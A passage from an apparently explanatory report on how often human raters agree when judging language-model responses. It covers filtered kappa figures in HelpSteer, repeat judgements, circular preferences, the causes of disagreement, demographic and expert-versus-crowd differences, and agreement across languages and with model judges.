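That would count as "substantial" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale. The calculation is approximate because 1.95 describes the combined labels, and individual ratings probably vary a little more. That would make the minimum slightly higher.

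Raters who never read the responses could do even better. If three people pick at random from the six answers for each pair, 60 of the 216 equally likely combinations span two points or less. In those 60, the average squared difference between two raters is about 1.47, compared with 8.6 expected by chance, so weighted kappa is 0.83. Kappa is this high because the filter keeps only the cases in which the random answers happened to be close together.

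With three raters choosing at random, the filter would discard 72% of the pairs, which should arouse suspicion, but with five it would discard none. Papers that report a kappa calculated after such a filter should also report the unfiltered kappa, the number of pairs removed and how many ratings each pair had.

HelpSteer2-Preference reports a raw kappa of 0.489, which means its raters agreed well above chance. Kappa rose to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair and removed the 10% of pairs whose ratings still spanned more than two points. They then removed another 22%, whose average rating rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878.

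The HelpSteer3-Preference paper reports agreement of 0.890 for its own filtered dataset and 0.878 for the older one, but these figures are not directly comparable. The 0.890 includes pairs whose average rounds to zero, while the 0.878 excludes them. The paper lists the 0.878 beside 9,125 pairs, which is the count before those pairs were removed. The comparable agreement figure for the older dataset is 0.843.

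### Does the multilingual subset have more disagreement?

Multilingual has the lowest kappa of the four HelpSteer3-Preference subsets. But its ratings are also less spread out, so less disagreement is expected by chance, and the same amount of observed disagreement gives a lower kappa. Raters who mostly answer "slightly better", for example, would differ by small amounts even if their answers were unrelated.

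Reversing the formula gives a rough estimate of the disagreement itself. Multiplying 1 − κ by twice the variance produces the average squared difference between two of the ratings that survived the filter:

| Subset | Pairs | Weighted kappa | Standard deviation | Approximate squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 0.896 | 2.042 | 0.87 |
| STEM | 4,918 | 0.894 | 2.056 | 0.90 |
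| Code | 8,857 | 0.897 | 1.923 | 0.76 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 0.857 | 1.700 | 0.83 |

By this estimate, the multilingual raters disagreed slightly less than the general ones. The gap isn't a reliable finding, since the standard deviations again describe combined labels, but it shows that a lower kappa doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement.

Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the narrower spread in the multilingual ratings. Translated managed the multilingual raters, while Scale AI managed the rest and may have trained them to give stronger answers. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, since they came from ShareGPT, an older collection of ChatGPT conversations. Neither reason is enough alone, because HelpSteer2-Preference had a narrow spread even though Scale AI supplied its raters, and the Code subset had a wide one even though its prompts also came from ShareGPT.

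### The case for filtering

A filter that distorts a measure of agreement can still improve training data. Developers who train on one label per pair want that label to be right, and they have little reason to trust it when raters disagree. Wang and colleagues give this reason for removing pairs with an average rating near zero from HelpSteer2-Preference.

Combining several raters' judgements gives better labels than relying on one. In OpenAI's summarisation project, a single rater matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the most common answer among three raters matched them 77% of the time. This improvement did not depend on removing difficult pairs.

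Some evidence suggests that noisy preference data makes reward models less accurate. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset of crowdworker comparisons, is a common example of such data. The HelpSteer2-Preference paper cites an earlier test of reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 70B. Those trained on HH-RLHF or one of two other datasets got at most 60% right on a set of difficult comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA had filtered, got more than 80%.

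However, that test doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the datasets had different prompts and raters. Wang and colleagues also point out in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that Anthropic's responses came from a few relatively weak models. Isolating the filter's effect would require training one reward model on all of NVIDIA's pairs and another on only those that passed the filter, then comparing them on pairs that neither filter had been applied to.

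Filtering out comparisons on which raters disagree loses little information if the disagreements are careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that most come from differences in taste or unclear prompts. If so, filtering removes from the reward model's training data the evidence that some users would have preferred the other response.

### When the same person judges twice

Two raters may disagree because they want different things, or because one or both would have answered differently on another day. Only repeat judgements by the same person can separate these explanations, and very few exist for preferences between language model responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, note that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person.

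The most direct test comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on an assistant's stored information about them. Participants compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

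People who had first said "much better" repeated their choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but the two groups had only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The overall repeat rate of 68% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, and probably more, because each person contributed several comparisons.

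Some of the 24 changes may have been small, because participants could answer "about the same" and a tie on the second occasion counted as a change. In the study's main data, 18% of judgements were ties. If the repeats had a similar share, about half of the changes would be ties rather than reversals.

The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on the 291 "much better" pairs out of 821. Its accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies to people's clear preferences, and is little evidence of how well the model would predict weaker ones.

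A self-agreement of 68% would change how one reads agreement between raters. Suppose that everyone has the same underlying preference on each pair, but that each judgement matches it only 80% of the time. One person judging twice will give the same answer when both judgements are right or both are wrong:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

Two different people with identical tastes will also agree 68% of the time. So the raters in the many studies that report 72% or 73% agreement could, in principle, have no lasting differences of taste. Finding out would require repeat judgements from the same raters on the same pairs.

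People can be more consistent when the question is narrower. In *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024), raters compared lists of cause-and-effect statements that a program had extracted from a text. They had written rules for what to prefer, such as wording close to the original, and they made the same choice in 90.5% of repeated comparisons. The published percentages fit a panel of seven raters, and 90.5% would be 19 of 21 repeats, so the test was probably very small.

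*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When raters saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But different raters agreed only modestly about overall similarity (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.373), so they seem to have had stable but different standards. These ratings measured similarity rather than preference, and a one-point change on a preference scale can turn a choice into a tie.

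In PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model responses from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person gave identical responses scores at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these scores as judgements made on separate occasions and conclude that many raters had no real preference.

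*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also reports 44 cases of one person scoring duplicates, which arose when several models, usually from the same family, gave identical responses to one prompt. If these are the same cases, as the matching number suggests, people scored the copies together and did not change their minds over time. Confusion or inattention could explain a gap of 90 points, but the difficulty of giving exactly equal scores with a slider could not. Because Ghafouri and colleagues selected cases with large gaps, the 44 examples can't show how often people contradict themselves.

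### Circular preferences

Raters can also contradict themselves without seeing any pair twice. A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than itself. The Bradley–Terry model and ordinary reward models both give each response or model a single score, so at least one of the three choices counts as an error under either.

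A group can produce a cycle even when every member is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) applies this old result from voting theory, the Condorcet paradox, to language models. Three raters are enough:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Of three raters, 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Asking the same raters again would not remove it, since none of them made a mistake.

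One person's preferences could also form a cycle if they change criteria between comparisons. They might prefer A to B for honesty, B to C for helpfulness, and C to A for following instructions. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of 216 to 363 such cycles by deliberately switching criteria across existing ratings of responses. The test sets therefore don't show that people choose this way.

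*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from judgements made by language models improved response selection, model ranking and training, and concluded that most of the cycles were noise. Measurements of how often people make circular choices between language model responses are much harder to find.

Any measurement of circular preferences would have to allow for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a rater truly ranks A above B and B above C, and gets each of the three comparisons right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The rater will still produce a cycle in 16% of cases, compared with 25% for someone guessing. A researcher would have to repeat the comparisons several times to tell a circular preference from a mistake.

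## Why do raters disagree?

Two raters may choose different responses because one of them made a mistake, because they read the prompt differently, or because they want different things from an assistant. Collecting more votes will average out careless mistakes. It doesn't help when the prompt is unclear, because the better response depends on what the user meant. When raters want different things, reducing their votes to a majority choice hides the disagreement.

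### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a user asks for a good introduction to Java. One response recommends a programming textbook, and the other recommends a history of the island. If two raters disagree about which response is better, their votes don't show why.

If one rater clicked carelessly, asking both again a few weeks later would probably reveal it, because people rarely make the same mistake twice. If they read the prompt differently, adding "I'm learning to program" to it would resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, and each choice fits a pattern in that rater's other judgements, such as a preference for short answers, the most likely cause is a difference in taste.

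Ignorance is harder to separate from taste, because raters who half remember the leap-year rule would choose the wrong answer every time and look as consistent as raters with a firm preference. A researcher would have to show them the rule and see whether they changed their minds.

Such checks are rare. More often, researchers collect pairs that raters disagreed on and try to infer the cause from the responses.

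### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt of this kind. They drew up a list of ten causes from 200 random pairs on which raters had opposed preferences, 100 each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
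|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one response describes the database in the first person, the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Is gold or silver better for a gift necklace? One response has 356 words, the other 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot: a numbered list or a page of headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems | 14% | 22% |
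| Complexity | What is Schrödinger's cat? Only one response brings in the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: one response objects, the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | "Three x 9 minus s3v3n": one response calls it impossible to evaluate, the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, one refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
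| Both refuse, in different ways | A question that assumes an ethnic group is privileged: both responses reject the premise, in different terms | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | How to find a generator of a multiplicative group: one response names a factoring method, the other a way of listing primes | 14% | 24% |

The three labellers agreed moderately well. Cohen's kappa, which counted a match only when two people chose exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. This agreement is respectable for such an open-ended task, but the cause of any one disagreement is still quite uncertain.

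The shares are also imprecise. Nearly all are even numbers, which suggests that they come from the 50 newly labelled pairs. If so, the 38% for verbosity is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way, and the gap between 14% and 24% for errors could easily be due to chance. The shares also depend on the choice of prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from an Anthropic collection of harmful requests, which probably explains why disputes about refusals are common there and rare in HelpSteer2.

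### Is most disagreement a matter of taste?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity and how raters interpret an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of disagreements.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence supports. The labellers inferred why strangers had disagreed from the prompt and the two responses, which can't show whether a rater clicked carelessly. If a rater who wanted the short answer about necklaces hit the wrong button, the labellers would still see a 356-word response and a 53-word one and attribute the disagreement to verbosity. None of the ten categories covers an inattentive rater. The "errors" category is for responses that contain mistakes, which raters may have missed or judged less serious.

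There is also no comparison with pairs on which the raters agreed. Language models' responses often differ in length and layout, so labellers could probably find a difference in verbosity in many of those pairs too. If 40% of agreed pairs also differed noticeably in length, the 38% and 44% in the table would explain very little of the disagreement. Labelling agreed pairs in the same way, without telling the labellers which pairs were which, would show how much each cause adds to disagreement.

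MultiPref could provide a stronger test. Its 189 raters judged about 225 pairs each, enough to check whether those who chose the short answer about necklaces also chose short answers elsewhere. A consistent preference like this would be good evidence that raters disagree because their tastes differ.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to this test, using stories. Raters hardly agreed on which story was better (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.070, raw agreement barely above 50%). On most qualities, one rater preferred stories from reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) 70–80% of the time. Another chose them overall only 36.7% of the time. Raters also differed in which qualities best predicted their overall choice, and the paper interprets the disagreement as "coherent evaluative strategies".

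This is plausible for fiction, but the patterns could have other explanations. The published percentages fit 30 comparisons per rater, and someone with no preference could easily choose one kind of story 11 times out of 30. Raters also judged the separate qualities and the overall winner on the same pair. Someone who picks a winner on a whim may then rate it higher for engagement too, which would make the answers look coherent. Repeating the comparisons later would show whether the preference lasts.

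The repeat judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that differences in taste don't fully explain why raters disagree. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so they didn't have to guess what the user meant and nobody else's taste was involved, yet they changed 32% of their judgements within three days. The test was small, but repeat judgements of this kind are needed to support Zhang and colleagues' claim about "most" disagreements. Taste is certainly one cause, but its share of the disagreement is unknown.

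### Do raters read the responses?

In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, which supplies participants for online studies. Each person judged ten pairs from Anthropic's crowdworker data, and three people judged each pair. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25.

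Raters often stopped reading early. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. A false statement in the last paragraph of a response may therefore lower a model's win rate less than the same statement in the first.

Skimming did not explain the disagreements. Raters who disagreed had covered 57% of the words and raters who agreed had covered 58%, a difference well within chance. (Nobody gets near 100%, because readers pass quickly over words like "the".) Those who disagreed read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses, which suggests indecision more than carelessness.

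Guessing from a vote how attentively a rater read can be misleading. In one pair, a user wants flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other digresses into the use of mayonnaise as a weapon. The recording shows that a rater who chose the second response had lingered over the remark about the weapon, although the vote looks like a misclick.

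The method probably makes people read more carefully than usual, because skimming is awkward through a small moving window. De Langis and colleagues also excluded the 1.9% of trials in which a rater had read less than a tenth of the words. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that attentive people disagree than that inattentive raters are rare. The results also don't distinguish raters torn between two good answers from raters unsure what the prompt means.

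### Reward models on divisive pairs

In training data that keeps only the majority's choice, a pair that split four raters three to one looks the same as a unanimous one. To test what reward models learn from such data, Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, some on majority choices and some on every rater's choice, and evaluated them on held-out pairs.

A reward model that recognised a divisive pair would put the probability that a user prefers its higher-scoring response closer to 50%. With Bradley–Terry reward models, the average probabilities on MultiPref were:

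| Test pairs | Trained on majority choices | Trained on every rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Raters held opposed preferences | 80% | 66% |
| Raters held strongly opposed preferences | 82% | 69% |

The model's confidence generally did not fall when the raters were divided. The exception was a slight drop on HelpSteer2, from 75% on agreed pairs to 72% on divisive ones, in the version trained on majority choices. With 74 to 178 pairs in each row, differences of two or three points are weak evidence. Training on every choice made the model less confident, but by about the same amount on divisive and agreed pairs.

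When raters are split, an assistant trained with such a reward model will learn to satisfy one side as if everyone agreed with it. This is hard to avoid when each response gets a single score. The reward model could score both responses equally, but it would then treat a pair that people feel strongly about the same as a pair that nobody can tell apart.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict the spread of raters' opinions as well as the average. They tested whether a model could tell a pair of responses that strongly divided raters from another pair, where guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models they had trained were right 44% to 49% of the time. The new ones reached 62% on MultiPref and up to 65% on HelpSteer2, with little or no loss of accuracy in predicting individual choices.

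A model can do slightly better than chance at predicting from the text which pairs raters will disagree on. This would be impossible if every disagreement were a random slip, so some disagreement depends on what is in the responses. Some pairs may be harder to judge, and raters may also have different tastes.

Model judges had the same fault as reward models. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When raters disagreed about whether a request should be refused, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Such a judge will score an assistant lower if its developer has it refuse whenever a substantial minority of users would want it to.

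### Age, politics and ethnicity

If individuals disagree because they want different things, groups may disagree for the same reason. The largest test of this is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and compared 28 models, most of them from 2025. Participants chose their own topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then picked an overall winner or a tie, and a winner on each of four qualities.

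The researchers divided participants into 22 overlapping groups by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. They measured how far each model's rank in a group was from its overall rank. The average distance was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

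Prolific employs all three researchers and sells access to participants sorted by age, politics and other traits, so it benefits commercially from a finding that rankings depend on who is asked. The company has released the data, so others can check the result.

Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for these shifts, but a rough calculation shows that it could be large. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Every comparison involves two of the 28 models, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, and its win rate would be uncertain by seven to nine points either way. If the models' true win rates were evenly spaced from 30% to 70%, neighbours would be 1.5 points apart, and a typical random error of about three points would move a model by two places even if every group had identical tastes.

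The published shifts should be less noisy than that, because the statistical model pulls each group's results towards the overall average. But shifts of 1.3 or 1.5 places are too small to show that ethnicity or politics matters much.

The evidence on age is better. The shift is nearly twice as large, although the age groups are about the same size as the others. Magistral also falls with age in both countries, which are separate samples. The tie rate rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest, and this is unlikely to be chance, given several thousand comparisons in each age group.

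Even a real difference between age groups could come from topic rather than taste, because participants chose what to ask about. If older users asked more about health, a model that is good on health and poor on programming would rank higher among them, even if everyone judged each response in the same way. To separate the effects of topic and taste, researchers would have to show the same responses to people of different ages.

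*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* covers more of the world, but it also can't show whether two people would disagree about the same response, because only one participant took part in each conversation. Its 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers include samples that match the British and American censuses. Each person filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a model, and every score is linked to that profile. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good response and sought out controversial and value-laden topics, where they expected people to differ.

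Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) is better suited to that question. It has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in five countries, and for some prompts many people judged the same set of responses.

### Crowd votes and expert votes

If mistakes cause much of the disagreement, experts who check the facts should agree with one another more than they agree with ordinary users. Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Arena votes about GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, and two weaker models. Their "experts" were the graduate students who had spent three to five minutes on each pair:

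| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | User and student 1 | User and student 2 | Student 1 and student 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 83% | 79% |

Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between users and students to users who made mistakes or overlooked false statements. They attribute disagreements between the students mainly to prompts with no single right answer. But the gap between users and students is large only for Llama. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users agreed with the second student more often than the first student did.

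They also describe the agreement between users and students as high, which overlooks how one-sided these contests were. The first student preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama in 89% of cases, so choosing GPT-4 Turbo every time would have matched that student more often than the users' votes did. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo 81% of the time. If the remaining votes are counted as wins for Llama, chance alone would produce about 75% agreement between the users and the first student, compared with the 73% observed. Both clearly thought GPT-4 Turbo was the better model, but there is no sign that they agreed on when Llama's answer was better. Agreement in the other three comparisons between users and students was above chance.

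When the students disagreed with the users, the students may not always have been right. Each Arena user wrote the prompt and knew what it was for, whereas a student had to work that out from the text. A search engine can show that a date is wrong, but not how many ideas the user wanted.

MultiPref allows a newer and larger comparison of crowdworkers and specialists, because two of each judged every pair. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two specialists gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs, counting ties, so expertise did not lead them to a single right answer. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two specialists, the groups gave different answers 23.6% of the time and chose opposite responses 9.2% of the time.

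Jha treats this as a large difference between the two kinds of rater. However, two groups with identical tastes would produce much the same figure. Suppose again that all the raters have the same underlying preference and each independently follows it 80% of the time, so that any two agree on 68% of pairs. Among the pairs on which both groups are unanimous, the share with opposite winners is

2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / 0.68² ≈ 11%

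The observed 9.2% is slightly lower. To show that specialists judge differently, a study would need at least four crowdworkers per pair, so that researchers could compare two crowdworkers with two others in the same way.

The models' win rates are better evidence that the two groups differ. Switching from specialists to crowdworkers changed the win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points but left the order of the six models the same. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically change its win rate by about one point. The rest may reflect a small difference in what the groups prefer, but only 189 people made all the judgements, so a few raters with strong habits could also have produced it.

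### Pay, time and effort

Better pay and more time might reduce mistakes, but the studies here don't test this. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour, or about £2.25 for the median participant, who took about 15 minutes to have a conversation and make one comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid $14 an hour. Its participants had about 30 minutes to build a profile of themselves and judge up to 15 pairs, which left less than two minutes a pair for those who judged all 15. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. The prompts, models and questions also differed, so comparing agreement across these studies wouldn't show whether pay matters. A useful experiment would randomly assign raters to different pay rates for judging the same pairs.

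How much careless work researchers find depends on how they look for it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. HUMAINE removed fewer than 1.6% of its participants. It used a language model to detect one-word messages, repeated text and abrupt changes of subject, and excluded people after three warnings. That check covers only the conversation, so someone could write thoughtful messages for 15 minutes and then vote at random.

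### Raters who use AI

A rater can also paste both responses into an assistant and copy its verdict. Most of the evidence about crowdworkers using language models comes from writing tasks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers from language models. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

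Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models in their work. One estimate was that 30–40% rely on them to produce text. In the other, 34% of participants on Prolific said they had used them for open-ended questions. Neither figure applies directly to preference judgements. Clicking A or B takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters have less reason to use a model, but checking two long technical answers is hard work, and a model would save them a lot of it.

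AI use would also be harder to detect in votes, which have no writing style, because the researchers in the survey mostly recognised AI by its writing style or by unusually fast work. Blocking copy and paste makes using AI harder, though a rater can still photograph the screen. Mouse tracking like de Langis and colleagues' would at least show whether anyone had read the text.

Raters who consult the same assistant will tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, so agreement figures would not expose this reliance and might conceal it. Researchers who use agreement to screen out careless workers would rate these workers among the best.

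## Do the judgements hold up across languages?

Most of the agreement figures so far come from raters who judged English. In another language, raters might agree less often or prefer a different model, and either can happen without the other. For example, Hindi speakers could agree with one another as often as English speakers do and still prefer a different model, because models write better in some languages than in others.

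When researchers recruit and instruct raters in the same way, agreement seems to vary little between languages, although the best evidence comes from raters grading outputs rather than choosing between them. Model rankings vary somewhat more, mostly among models that perform similarly.

### Grades in 47 language varieties

The widest test is Meta's *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which studied how well models write like native speakers in 47 language varieties. These include several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese, as well as Hindi and Urdu typed in Latin letters. The team wrote prompt templates in English, such as a question about helping a host family prepare for a holiday. Native speakers translated the templates and filled in a local country, nationality or festival.

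At least three native speakers from the region graded the two responses to each prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt tested one quality: fluency, tone, fit with local culture, or local facts. The raters had passed a screening test and had a written description of each grade. In every language, one or two trained experts gave them feedback. The dataset has 81,014 judgements on 6,423 pairs.

Krippendorff's alpha between the raters was 0.84 overall. It ranged from 0.79 (Czech, Russian and European Spanish) to 0.85 (Gujarati and Swahili) across language varieties, and averaged 0.82 over 45 of them. English was in the middle, with 0.81 for Australian English and 0.83 for British and Indian English. Each variety has only about 137 pairs, so chance could explain most of the spread.

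Agreement depended more on what the raters were grading than on their language. Among Australians alone, alpha was 0.73 for fluency and 0.89 for tone, a wider gap than between any two languages.

Instructions may matter too. Whitehouse and colleagues first ran a pilot in five languages they spoke themselves, and even they struggled to agree on how well responses fit the local culture. They then rewrote the prompts and guidelines. In the main study, the share of grades within one point of each other rose from 74% to 92% in both German and Hindi, but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Because the prompts and raters had also changed, these differences can't be attributed to the new guidelines alone.

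### Grades and choices

The 0.84 measures agreement on grades, and raters can agree well on grades while disagreeing about which response is better. In this invented example, two raters grade two pairs of responses:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, response A | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt 1, response B | 4 | 5 |
| Prompt 2, response A | 2 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, response B | 1 | 2 |

The two raters' grades never differ by more than one point, and alpha is 0.82, but Rater 1 prefers A for both prompts and Rater 2 prefers B. Alpha is high because both raters think the responses to the first prompt are good and the responses to the second are bad. A preference depends only on the difference between the two responses to the same prompt.

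Real raters are unlikely to be this contrary. But two strong models often give answers of similar quality, and a one-point disagreement can then reverse the preference. NVIDIA's raters had the same problem in English. They agreed less when preferences were calculated by subtracting their grades than when they chose between answers directly.

The 0.84 is also hard to reconcile with another of the published results. Across all languages, 80% of the grades that two people gave the same response were within one point of each other. The other 20% therefore differed by at least two points, which makes the average squared difference at least 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The grades have a standard deviation of 1.20, so two grades drawn at random would have an average squared difference of 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. If alpha uses squared differences, as is usual for numerical grades, it can't be higher than

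1 − 0.8/2.88 ≈ 0.72

The 0.84 may come from a rank-based version of alpha, or from ratings that the team had already cleaned or combined. This doesn't much affect the comparison between languages, provided the team treated every language the same way, but it does make 0.84 a poor benchmark for other studies.

### Direct choices in Indian languages and Chinese

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected three judgements per pair, whereas earlier multilingual evaluations often collected only one. It compared 30 models in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Kannada, Marathi, Odia, Bengali, Gujarati and Punjabi. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Telugu prompt asks why a woman's parents traditionally pay for the birth of her first child.

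The raters worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits mainly in rural and marginalised communities. They read both responses on a smartphone, chose one or called a tie, and recorded a spoken reason of 20 to 35 seconds. Each judgement took about five minutes and paid 10 rupees. Most of the raters interviewed afterwards had never worked with language models before.

Over 21,690 pairs, two raters gave the same answer about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.54. Whitehouse and colleagues compare this with their own alpha of 0.84 and describe their agreement as higher. The comparison is unfair because alpha on a five-point scale can treat nearby ratings as partial agreement, while Fleiss' kappa counts only exact matches.

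Raw agreement of 70% is higher than the 44% to 67% found in the English studies that counted ties, most likely because many of the pairs were easy. The 30 models included GPT-4o, then OpenAI's best, and small models that could barely write the language. When Watts and colleagues repeated a tenth of the pairs with the responses in swapped positions, the verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time, compared with 68% for people who judged answers to their own ChatGPT questions twice.

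Agreement also depended on the topic. Kappa was 0.57 for health and finance but 0.50 for local culture. This gap is as large as the one between the most and least consistent languages in the MENLO data, and it appeared among raters working under the same rules. If a study includes more cultural questions in one language than in another, researchers could easily mistake an effect of topic for an effect of language.

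Raters agreed even more often in Chinese. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three doctoral students, all native speakers, judged 300 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. Any two of them agreed on 77% to 80% of pairs. Jin and colleagues note that this exceeds the 60–75% common in earlier work. But the responses came from a pool of 65 models, and the largest had nearly 500 times as many parameters as the smallest. The raters also had similar educations and a shared interest in computer science. Either fact could explain the higher agreement, even if the language made no difference.

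None of these studies had people compare pairs of responses in both English and another language under the same rules. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 comes closest, but its filter and the narrower spread of its multilingual ratings make the English and multilingual kappas hard to compare.

### Model judges and native speakers

Native raters are scarce and expensive in many languages, so researchers often use a model judge and check a sample of its choices against people's. The resulting figures measure how well people agree with the model, not how well they agree with each other.

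In the ten Indian languages, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and the majority of three raters, compared with 0.54 between individual raters. The true gap between GPT-4 and a typical rater is probably larger, because a majority of three is steadier than one person. A judge as good as a typical rater should therefore agree with the majority more often than two raters agree with each other. GPT-4 agreed with people most on health and finance (0.55) and less on culture (0.44), and its agreement was lowest in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

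Ties caused part of the disagreement between GPT-4 and people. When raters had marked both responses as containing invented facts, people still chose a winner 53% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 87% of the time. Such pairs are common in languages that most models write badly, so a judge that seldom calls a tie will often disagree with people in those languages.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, with one native speaker in each of three languages. Each speaker judged about 100 pairs. Cohen's kappa between the speaker and the judge was 0.657 in English, 0.627 in Korean and 0.646 in Chinese. When neither called a tie, they chose the same response 88% to 93% of the time.

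Yoon and colleagues conclude that the judge is no worse outside English. But with 100 pairs, each kappa has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the study could have missed a moderate drop. Each language also had only one person judging, so a difference between languages could reflect differences between the three individuals.

Results were much worse for spoken questions. Ogunremi, Jurafsky and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, tested models that listen to a question and answer in text. They compared two of these with a simpler system that first transcribes the question and then passes it to a text model. Three native speakers judged each pair in Arabic, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Korean, Portuguese and Turkish. The researchers compared the consensus of the three with the choice of a model judge, Cohere's Command A:

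| Speech model compared with the simpler system | Raw agreement, people and judge | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.6% | 0.186 | 70% |
| GPT-Audio | 52.4% | 0.185 | 42% |

Ogunremi and colleagues take the first row as evidence that the judge captures human preferences reasonably well, especially for Qwen2.5-Omni, but the kappas show that agreement beyond chance was equally poor for both models. The last column, calculated by reversing the kappa formula, shows that people and the judge would have agreed on 70% of the Qwen pairs by chance, presumably because one side usually won. The judge could identify which system was better overall, but it was unreliable at picking the better answer in a particular pair.

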